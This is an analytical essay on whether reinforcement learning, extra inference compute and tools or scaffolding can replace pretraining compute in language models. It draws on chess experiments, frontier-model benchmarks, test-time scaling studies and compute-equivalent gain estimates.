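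Part of the rise in RL's share probably comes from holding the model at 20 million parameters, because a model that small runs out of capacity and then gains little from more pretraining. Shen and colleagues also used their formula to search hypothetical models of up to 2 billion parameters. When the model could grow with the budget, the best RL share rose only from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. A 28% share means about 39 FLOP of RL for every 100 FLOP of pretraining, and pretraining compute keeps growing too.

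RL improved pass@16, the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, much less. Pass@16 rose for the smallest model, but for the larger ones it stayed almost flat or fell slightly, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often helped more. The larger models became much more reliable without solving many more puzzles overall.

To check whether these findings apply to text, the researchers pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical. They saved 14 checkpoints along the way and gave each one the same fine-tuning, followed by RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. As in the earlier results, lower loss predicted a higher score after RL, and RL produced larger gains after longer pretraining. However, the experiment used only one model size and one pretraining run, so loss and token count changed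 together and their effects can't be separated.

All of these runs are tiny. The largest chess runs used about a millionth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in some AI laws. Chess puzzles are also close to ideal for RL, since each has one checkable solution and none requires an obscure fact, so RL probably replaces less pretraining in most other tasks.

### Frontier models with nearly the same loss

No frontier developer has published an experiment like this, but the loss and index figures that Kaplan released in December 2026 allow a rougher comparison. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, adds three Anthropic models to the OpenAI ones.

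| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Reasons at length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 | No |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 | Optional |

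Lorica attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. This is reasonable but incomplete. Because o3 also writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, it uses far more inference compute per question than GPT-4o, so the gap reflects the combined effect of RL and extra inference compute.

Some pairs of models in the table come closer to isolating the effect of post-training. The scores of o1 and o3, which both reason at length, are 6.5 points apart. Those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which don't, are 3 points apart. The bigger jumps, 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 and 7 points from Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet, came when the models began to reason at length. There is no obvious way to divide those jumps between RL and inference, because RL taught the models to use long reasoning well. Even the closer pairs don't fully isolate post-training, since o3 may think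 for longer than o1.

GPT-4.5 has the best base model in the table. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points higher. At that rate, pretraining alone would have to lower GPT-4o's loss by about 0.062 to match o3. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, so RL and long reasoning together gave o3 the equivalent of nearly three years of pretraining progress. But two models are far too few to estimate the rate reliably, and GPT-4.5's 10 points include whatever its own post-training added.

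Turning this into a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how much of the loss more training could remove. With the Chinchilla exponent, lowering the loss from 0.904 to 0.842 would take about 1.6 times as much pretraining compute if all of the loss is removable, and about 6 times as much if only 0.25 of the 0.904 is. Epoch AI's own rough estimate is somewhat higher, with post-training for reasoning cutting the pretraining needed about tenfold. The gain is large under all of these estimates, but its size ranges from about 1.6 to 10 times. The estimates also cover only the step from models without long reasoning to models with it, which a developer can take only once.

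OpenAI's newest models suggest that the base model still matters. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematics problems once their loss had fallen to about 0.76, compared with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. RL had also improved by then, so o3's base model might have been able to solve such problems with more RL. But the result is what we would expect if RL works better on stronger base models, as it did in chess.

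### Progress at a fixed loss

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a better test because outsiders can measure the base models' loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured this loss for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a linear function of its base model's loss and its release date. The release date stands in for everything that improved scores at a given base-model loss.

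At a fixed base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so improvements outside the base model's loss account for about 52% of that rise (35% to 75%). The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text, so it is less of a concern that OpenAI measured its loss only on code.

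All 19 models were reasoning models, so the 6.9 points a year exclude the one-off jump from the arrival of long reasoning. Besides the gains from RL, the figure includes gains from better fine-tuning data and longer reasoning. It also includes any gains from training on the outputs of stronger models, which would come partly from those models' pretraining.

Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading closed models, or to a world in which developers can't improve their base models at all. The chess results are a reason to doubt that it applies in such a world. If RL produces larger gains on better base models, then some of the post-training progress in the data may have depended on base models improving at the same time, and it would slow if they stopped. On the other hand, developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put much more effort into everything else.

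### Ten thousand times more RL?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that RL is a very inefficient way to turn compute into capability. He bases this on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising with both RL compute and inference compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) goes through the calculation. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from around 33% to around 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases instead of two. Matching 100 times more inference compute therefore takes 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord checked this against the training curve for o3, and against comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5, and found them broadly consistent.

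Ord estimates that inference compute has to grow roughly 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which used to separate one GPT generation from the next. RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference compute for the same gain, six instead of three, so it would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold.

Even at such a poor rate, scaling RL was worthwhile while it used only a small fraction of the compute that pretraining did. Once the two are equal, multiplying RL compute by ten makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord therefore thinks the gains that RL can deliver for little extra compute are nearly used up, leaving inference compute as the main thing to scale.

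Epoch AI finds the argument useful but gives little weight to the 10,000 figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the charts contain few data points, and the slopes may depend on details that outsiders can't see. RL methods also improve. In one study of RL scaling, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on comparable benchmarks, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute when it was such a small part of the cost, and that much of the effort since then has gone into new kinds of tasks rather than pushing mathematics and coding as far as possible.

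The first objection to the slope matters a great deal because the slope is in the exponent. If better methods have doubled it, the factor of 10,000 falls to 100, and RL becomes as effective as inference compute. Shen and colleagues trained their chess models with GRPO, so their results may also understate what current RL can do. Ord's figure reasonably describes OpenAI's first reasoning models on competition mathematics, but it is a poor guide to RL in late 2026.

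Epoch AI largely accepts Ord's other claim, that RL helps mainly by letting models make productive use of longer outputs. It also agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more inference compute, adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL. But it points out that RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models couldn't complete with any amount of inference compute, including many of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. (The lasting cost of those longer outputs is a separate problem.)

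Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says it used more compute to post-train its model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. That puts post-training at more than half of the total compute, compared with the roughly 28% that worked best in the chess calculations. So a company with a commercial product found heavy post-training worth paying for, in a field where a computer can run the code and check the result. But we can't tell how much pretraining RL replaced without knowing how well a larger base model with less RL would have done.

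### Ceilings that depend on the task

These rates are all averages over particular tests, and the tests differ greatly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how far post-training can take a base model with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores from about 7,000 versions of open models, since many developers and hobbyists post-train the same base models in different ways. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed, which they treat as the practical ceiling.

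If post-training were steadily replacing pretraining, the ceiling for a fixed amount of compute should rise over time. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting the ceiling to models from one period and counting how many models from the next period scored above it. The ceiling barely moved on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a mixed set of difficult tasks) and MUSR (reasoning about long stories). The main exception was MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard competition problems, on which newer models kept scoring above the old ceiling. The ceiling also rose on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, but by less.

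A second analysis used parameter count instead of compute. By the end of the period, the best models with 13 billion parameters reached about 94% on MATH Lvl 5, up from 3% at the start. On MMLU-Pro they reached only 52%, up from 15%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Base models scored close to the post-trained ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Lvl 5. This fits the idea that post-training can improve how a model uses its knowledge but can't easily supply knowledge it lacks.

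Even in mathematics, better post-training seems to have added to heavy pretraining more than it replaced it. A model with few parameters can still have had a lot of pretraining. Training 13 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than enough to pretrain a much larger model on less text. When Zhang and colleagues compared newly released models by pretraining compute, they found that the ceiling on mathematics performance had risen mainly for models with a lot of it, with little sign of improvement for those with less.

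The stable ceilings may also come partly from the way the leaderboard gives its tests. In its standard set-up, the four tests with stable ceilings are multiple-choice, and the software checks which option the model assigns the highest probability. The models write out an answer only on the mathematics and instruction-following tests. A model that can't reason before answering gets little benefit from having learned to reason. If long reasoning had been allowed, the ceiling for graduate-level science would probably have moved as well, though the ceiling for factual recall would have moved less.

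Contamination is another worry with mathematics, because models may have seen the test problems during training. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models released after the 2025 AIME competition did better on its problems than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. They found no clear evidence of this among 90 models, though they couldn't rule out a modest effect.

### Does RL teach anything new?

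How much pretraining RL can replace depends on what RL does to a model, which is disputed. If RL only brings out abilities that the base model already has, pretraining limits what RL can achieve. If RL can create new abilities, that limit may be much higher or may not exist.

Shen and colleagues describe three positions from 2025. Yue and colleagues argued that RL mostly sharpens reasoning patterns the base model already favours. They found that base models solve at least as many problems as their RL-trained versions when each model gets many attempts at a problem. Yuan and colleagues argued that RL combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues found both, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and outright failure on others.

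How much RL appears to improve a model depends on the number of attempts allowed, because RL can make the model's first answer much more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. Suppose a base model solves a problem 5% of the time, which gives it a 99% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 becomes twelve times higher, but pass@100 hardly changes.

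The chess models allow a more direct test, because researchers can see the probability that a model gives to every legal move. Pure sharpening would raise each probability to the same power and rescale the results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move becomes more likely, and the moves stay in the same order. Shen and colleagues found that RL did sharpen the models on average, but that this rule fitted the data only moderately well and the amount of sharpening varied a lot between positions.

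On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked among its top three. On harder puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%. But harder puzzles also had more cases where RL made the model more confident in a wrong move and left the correct one outside the top three. These failures help explain why pass@16 barely rose even though RL uncovered some correct moves.

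A model that plays a move with a probability of 4% can already find it, and would do so at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance of playing all three is about 1 in 16,000. RL that makes each move likely lets the model regularly find a solution it would almost never have found before. Whether to call that a new ability or an old one brought out is partly a matter of wording. In practice, RL is limited by its need for some successful attempts to learn from, and a model with better pretraining produces more of them.

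After RL, the chess models considered more alternatives and chose better among them, but they didn't look any further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

For most users, sharpening is a good replacement for pretraining. Someone who asks for a working program wants the first answer to be right and doesn't care whether a larger base model would have solved more problems in 16 tries. Sharpening is worth less when attempts take little compute and a computer can identify the correct one, because the base model can then reach many of the same answers by trying again.

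## How much pretraining can inference compute replace?

A developer can also make up for a weaker base model by running it for longer on each question. By most estimates, making up for a tenfold cut in pretraining compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute on problems that the model sometimes solves. This substitution works over a wide range when a computer can check whether an answer is right, but over a much narrower range when there is no way to check. More attempts don't help on problems that the model never solves.

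### Four ways to spend more compute on a question

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the text it works from, so it may be able to do a calculation in twenty small steps that it can't do in one. RL has made longer reasoning much more effective, but the individual steps still have to be reliable. If the model doesn't correct its mistakes, a chain of 100 steps comes out right 37% of the time if each step is right 99% of the time, but only 0.6% of the time if each step is right 95% of the time.

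In repeated sampling, the model makes many independent attempts and a rule picks one. The rule can be a majority vote, a test the answer must pass, or the highest score from a second model (best-of-N).

In revision, the model is given its earlier attempts and tries to write a better one. This suits answers that are nearly right. In search, a checker evaluates the answer before it is finished. For example, the model might write 16 possible first steps, of which the checker keeps the best four. The model then writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

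All four methods depend on the base model. Selection rules and searches can only choose right answers or good steps that the model has generated.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If its success rate is zero, the chance stays zero however many attempts it makes. Otherwise, the number of attempts needed to reach a given chance is roughly inversely proportional to the success rate. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 102 attempts to reach the same 64%, and one that succeeds 0.01% of the time needs about 10,000.

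How much inference compute it takes to replace pretraining depends on how far the success rate falls when pretraining is cut. If a tenfold cut lowers the success rate on a problem from 5% to 1%, five times as many attempts make up for it. If the same cut lowers the rate on another problem from 5% to 0.01%, the developer needs 500 times as many.

A benchmark contains both kinds of problem, so its average success rate is a poor guide to how many more problems extra attempts will solve. Suppose the average is 5%, but the model almost always fails on most problems and does fairly well on a few. With one plausible spread (a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1.9), 20 attempts solve about 23% of the problems, compared with 64% if every problem had a 5% success rate. Even 1,000 attempts solve only 48%. The early attempts solve the easier problems, and the model is much less likely to solve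 the rest. More pretraining can make some of those problems easier for the model to solve. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, more pretraining often raised pass@16 when more RL left it flat.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

The classic comparison predates reasoning models. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on 500 test problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They fine-tuned one version of the model to revise its answers and trained a checker to score each step of a solution. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

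The best method depended on the problem's difficulty. Easy problems gained most from revision, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. Search helped at the third and fourth difficulty levels, but a large search budget made results worse on easy problems because the search found solutions that the checker scored too highly, such as ones padded with repetitive steps. No method made much progress at the hardest level. Choosing the method by difficulty matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute.

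They then compared the small model, with extra inference compute, to a model with about 14 times as many parameters that answered once. Multiplying the parameters by M raises both the training bill and the running bill by M. To spend the same total, the small model can multiply its inference compute by:

M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it was pretrained on. The 3 appears because training takes three times as much compute per token as inference. When R is 0.16, meaning the model serves few queries, the small model gets about 258 times as much inference compute per question. At R = 0.79 it gets about 63 times as much, and at R = 22 only about 16 times.

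Extra inference compute worked better than a larger model on easy and medium questions, and on some hard ones when R was low. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, and on more of the hard ones as R rose. Snell and colleagues conclude that pretraining and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

The comparison somewhat favored inference. Snell and colleagues gave the larger model only one attempt, so they didn't test whether a small model with search can beat a large model with search. They scaled up only the parameters and kept the training text fixed, although a larger model trained on more text would probably have used the same compute better. They also didn't count the compute for the 2,048 attempts used to judge each problem's difficulty. On the other hand, PaLM 2-S* could barely revise or check its own work without special fine-tuning, and current models do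 both routinely. The boundary between medium and hard problems has moved a long way since 2024, but Snell and colleagues defined difficulty relative to the base model, and resampling still doesn't help with problems that a model never solves.

### What a tenfold cut in pretraining costs

Comparing checkpoints from a single pretraining run avoids most of the differences between models. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, did this with OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The researchers gave each checkpoint primary-school word problems, each with a worked solution containing a planted error. They then added "Wait," to prompt the model to reconsider, and added it twice for the inference comparison.

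For the model with 32 billion parameters, the researchers plotted the pretraining compute of each checkpoint against the inference compute it used to solve a given number of problems. These curves, called isoquants, show that inference compute can substitute for pretraining compute, because checkpoints with more pretraining needed less inference. Every checkpoint had the same number of parameters, so each word took the same compute to generate, and the savings came entirely from writing fewer words. The checkpoints were base models without RL, so the trade-off doesn't depend on post-training. But recovering from a planted error is a narrow skill, and the researchers removed one outlying checkpoint from the plot.

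Epoch AI's research gives the broadest set of exchange rates between training and inference compute, covering five techniques. Tree search, repeated sampling with a checker and step-by-step reasoning reduce training compute but require more inference compute. Distillation and overtraining (training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends) use more training compute to reduce inference compute. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. For AlphaCode, which wrote competition programs by generating huge numbers of candidates, the figure was about 30 times as much inference compute. Combining techniques might raise the training saving to a factor of 100 or 1,000, but no further, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

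They made an exception for tasks where checking an answer is cheap and a failed attempt does no harm, such as proving a theorem in a formal system. There, they thought a million times more inference could replace a factor of 1,000 in training. Ord's estimate that inference must grow 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining lies in the middle of the general range. (The rate also affects the cheapest way to split a budget: at one for one, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* recommends spending equal amounts on each.)

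These estimates mostly predate reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) repeated them with public test results for recent models, grouping the models by estimated training compute and averaging the ten best scores at each number of tokens. To score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens over the whole test. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but a factor of 14 is about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

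The increase in inference compute is probably smaller than the increase in tokens, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token. If it had about a third as many parameters, as the Chinchilla law would suggest, generating 14 times the tokens would take roughly four and a half times the inference compute. These estimates rest on one score on one test. The groups also contain models of different ages, so some of the models with less pretraining may have had better training text or more RL, which would make inference look like a better substitute than it is.

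Ruiloba Portilla also compares two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose five times as fast with extra tokens as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, where agents handle customer requests, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens. In general, the larger model gained more than the smaller one on the harder tests, where a developer short of pretraining compute would most need inference compute to help. Each rate of improvement comes from only two settings, low and high effort, so the ratios are rough.

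### Planning training and sampling together

Developers can use the Chinchilla law to decide how to train a model that will answer once. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the law to a model that will make k attempts. It fixes a training budget, 6ND, and an inference budget, 2Nk per token of output. A smaller model can make more attempts within the same inference budget because each attempt takes less compute.

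Their first formulation adds a term to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is now the average of −log(pass@k) over the problems in a task. The last term is the extra error from having too few attempts, and it shrinks as a power of k.

The second formulation predicts accuracy directly. It uses the Chinchilla loss to predict both the model's average success rate and how widely that rate varies between problems. It assumes that the success rates follow a Beta distribution, whose parameters a and b depend on the model's size and training, and averages pass@k over it:

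accuracy = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

B is the beta function. This step avoids applying the pass@k formula to the average success rate, which in the earlier example wrongly gave 64% instead of 23%.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 small models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, tested on eight simple tasks. Under both versions, the optimal model is much smaller and trained on much more text than under the Chinchilla law. To check this, they fitted both versions to 85 conventionally trained models and predicted the results of 21 heavily overtrained ones. The first version's predictions were off by 2.8% on average and the second's by 8.4%.

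The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks at equal training and inference budgets. In LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and scored 49.9%, while the best conventional model had 455 million and scored 27.3%. By the budget formulas, the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and was allowed 27 attempts, while the large one was trained on about 20 and was allowed two. Fine-tuning slightly weakened the case for overtraining but didn't reverse it.

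Both models in that comparison used the same amount of pretraining compute. One had fewer parameters, trained on more text, and used more inference compute to make up for its smaller size. The result therefore supports training smaller models on more text, but it is little evidence on whether developers could use less pretraining compute. Commercial developers have been moving in the same direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model sizes shrink by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla optimum.

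The two formulas imply different results for unlimited attempts. In the first, more attempts shrink only the last term. The errors from too few parameters and too little text remain, so attempts can't replace all pretraining. In the second, nearly every problem has a success rate above zero, so enough attempts would solve nearly all of them. Each conclusion follows from the form of the equation, and experiments on models this small can't show which is right for frontier models. Roberts and colleagues extend their curves to 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the compute of their largest runs. They also count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect checker.

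### When the checker is imperfect

A simple mathematical model describes what happens with a worse one. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the language model with a statistical one that predicts a number. It draws k predictions from a bell curve, and a judge picks the one closest to what the judge believes is the truth. With a perfect judge and many samples, the expected squared error is:

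error ≈ (π s² / k²) × exp(Δ² / s²)

Here s is the spread of the predictions and Δ is the distance between their centre and the truth. Doubling the number of samples cuts the error to a quarter, but the exponential term grows quickly when the truth lies far outside the model's usual range. If Δ is equal to s, the term is 2.7. If Δ is three times s, the term is about 8,100, and the model needs 55 times as many samples for the same error. This is the continuous equivalent of a very low success rate, because the model can produce the right answer but hardly ever produces anything near it.

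When the judge is very inaccurate, drawing more samples reduces the error only up to a point, beyond which extra inference compute increases it. More samples give the judge more chances to score a wrong answer highly, just as PaLM 2-S*'s search found solutions that its checker overrated.

Halder and Pehlevan also compare extra samples with extra training data. When the judge is good and the task is easy, a given percentage increase in samples reduces the error much more than the same increase in data. As the task gets harder, which in their model means the data is noisier, extra training data helps more and the advantage of extra samples shrinks.

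Halder and Pehlevan tested the main predictions on language models with primary-school mathematics problems. When a general-purpose model with a simple prompt judged the answers of Llama-3-8B, results improved up to a certain number of samples and then got worse. With a specialised judge that checked each step of the reasoning, errors kept falling almost steadily as the number of samples grew. They treat the agreement as only qualitative, since a linear model with bell-curve noise is very different from a language model.

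### Where frontier models stop improving

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 30 million tokens per attempt. The models could submit repeated answers, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each one was right. The paper counted a curve of score against tokens as flat if, at the largest budget, the score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

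| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Where the curves flatten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Within the usual budget, for all six models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Mostly between the usual and largest budgets |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Earlier for the two oldest models; newer ones mostly still rising |
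| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Varies by model |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | Still rising for all six |

The gains on the two software tests are small because their usual budgets are already large, and most of the improvement from inference compute comes at smaller budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a great deal between models.

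In a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI found that the success rate on its cyber tasks rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If each doubling adds three points, going from 40% to 70% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many tokens.

Once a model's performance stops improving with more inference compute, extra inference can't make up for a weaker model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the tasks than older models with the same budget, and that on FrontierMath and the hacking exercises the improvement was largest on the hardest tasks. Better pretraining may not be the reason, because post-training can also teach a model to make use of a long attempt, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

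Large token counts can also make inference seem to be replacing pretraining when the tasks are just longer. For inference to replace pretraining, a weaker model with more tokens has to match a stronger model on the same task. AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. Much of that increase comes from letting the agent finish tasks that the smaller budget would have cut short. The essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this point about progress in general. Its author suspects that models improved in 2025 mostly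 in ways other than making better use of extra inference on a given task, though mathematics olympiad results are a likely exception.

### Cheap checks and missing knowledge

Code and formal proofs come closest to the ideal case. In *WybeCoder* (2026), models write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, and a computer checks the proofs. The performance of four frontier models showed no sign of levelling off over several orders of magnitude of inference compute. Automatic checking extended the range over which inference compute helped, but the three larger models all still did better than the smaller one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

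Agents working on more general tasks often get worse if they run for too long. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains and found that accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. One reason was that the growing record of earlier work interfered with the agents' reasoning, so they lost correct answers they had already found.

In AISI's experiments, McFadyen and colleagues normally gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only its first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change, because models that reached a correct repair kept it. Scores on HealthBench fell sharply, because models found good answers and then replaced them with worse ones. A model repairing software can run the code to see whether a change works, but a model giving medical advice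 has no such test. In a small pilot, using another language model as the judge made up much of the drop in scores on some benchmarks.

Checking can even seem to supply knowledge that a model lacks. On Humanity's Last Exam, which the models took without tools, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software told them whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. A model that doesn't know the year of an obscure treaty and picks at random from 200 plausible years has a 39% chance of naming the right one at least once in 100 independent guesses. If someone marks each guess, the model can stop at the right year, but outside an exam, anyone able to mark the guesses would already know the answer. Without marking, the model has no reason to prefer any of the years it guessed, and a majority vote will only find the one it happened to guess most often.

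## How much pretraining can tools and scaffolding replace?

Scaffolding can replace a lot of pretraining when a task needs information the model's parameters don't contain, such as this morning's news or the result of running a program. In 2023, tools and similar techniques often gave the same improvement as 5 to 20 times more training compute. By 2026, most agents already had a competent harness, and switching to another competent one usually changed results much less than switching models did.

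### What a harness adds

A search tool can supply recent news and facts that the model never learned, but how much it helps depends on how the harness uses it. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares a basic harness with an improved one on a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The question comes from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The basic harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the article on the producer in 128 attempts. The improved harness based its second query on the results of the first search. It found the article 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times.

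Other tools give exact results. A calculator avoids the wrong digits a model may produce when it multiplies two eight-digit numbers token by token. Running a program's tests shows whether a repair works, so the model can correct a failed attempt or choose between several.

A harness also manages memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and a long task can exceed that limit. The harness mini-SWE-agent, roughly 100 lines of code with a command line as its only tool, keeps the whole history. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used it to run Qwen3.8-27B on 45 hard software repairs, and the history outgrew the context window on 11 of them. The harnesses Claude Code and OpenCode, which condense older text, lost at most one attempt this way, but they also failed most of the tasks on which mini-SWE-agent exceeded the context window. A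 harness can also divide a job among several copies of the model, each starting with an empty context window.

### Converting a technique into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare techniques that help on different tests. First, measure the score of a model trained with compute C. Then measure its score with the technique added. Next, use the scaling curve for models without the technique to find C′, the training compute that would give the same higher score. The last step is a division:

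compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples is a checker that picks the best of many answers to a mathematics problem. Researchers had trained an older version on whether final answers were right, and a newer one on human ratings of each step. The newer checker raised the score by 8 percentage points. With the older kind of checker, a model with about 200 times more pretraining compute scored 72% instead of 52%, a gain of 20 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to 8/20 of that 200-fold increase on the logarithmic scale:

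200^(8/20) ≈ 8

So the new checker was worth about an eightfold increase in training compute. Most of the other estimates are lower bounds, found by identifying a small model with the technique that beats a larger one without it. Toolformer, for example, outscored GPT-3 on facts, mathematics and dates with a twentieth of the training compute, so its gain on those tests was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. It gained nothing on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

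Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five classes. The table gives an example of each.

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: calculator, search engine and others | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
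| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI's article of the same title summarizes the gains as equal to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. That cost excludes human labour and extra inference. The results are for 2023 models, and the inventors of each technique had often chosen the tests.

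The estimates also depend heavily on the comparison models. In Google's PaLM models, step-by-step reasoning seemed to help as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute, but the largest of these models had been trained on too little text for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with another family of models, reasoning was equivalent to only 1.2 to 2 times the training compute on seven of eight tests.

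### When the measure breaks down

The scaling curve is the weak point in estimates of how much training compute a technique can replace. Suppose a technique adds 10 points to a score. If ten times more training compute adds 20 points, the technique is worth about 3.2 times more compute. If tenfold compute adds 5 points, the same technique is worth 100 times more, and if it adds only 1 point, 10 billion times more. The estimate rises only because additional pretraining raises the score less. Since the slope is in the exponent, a small error in measuring a nearly flat curve changes the estimate enormously.

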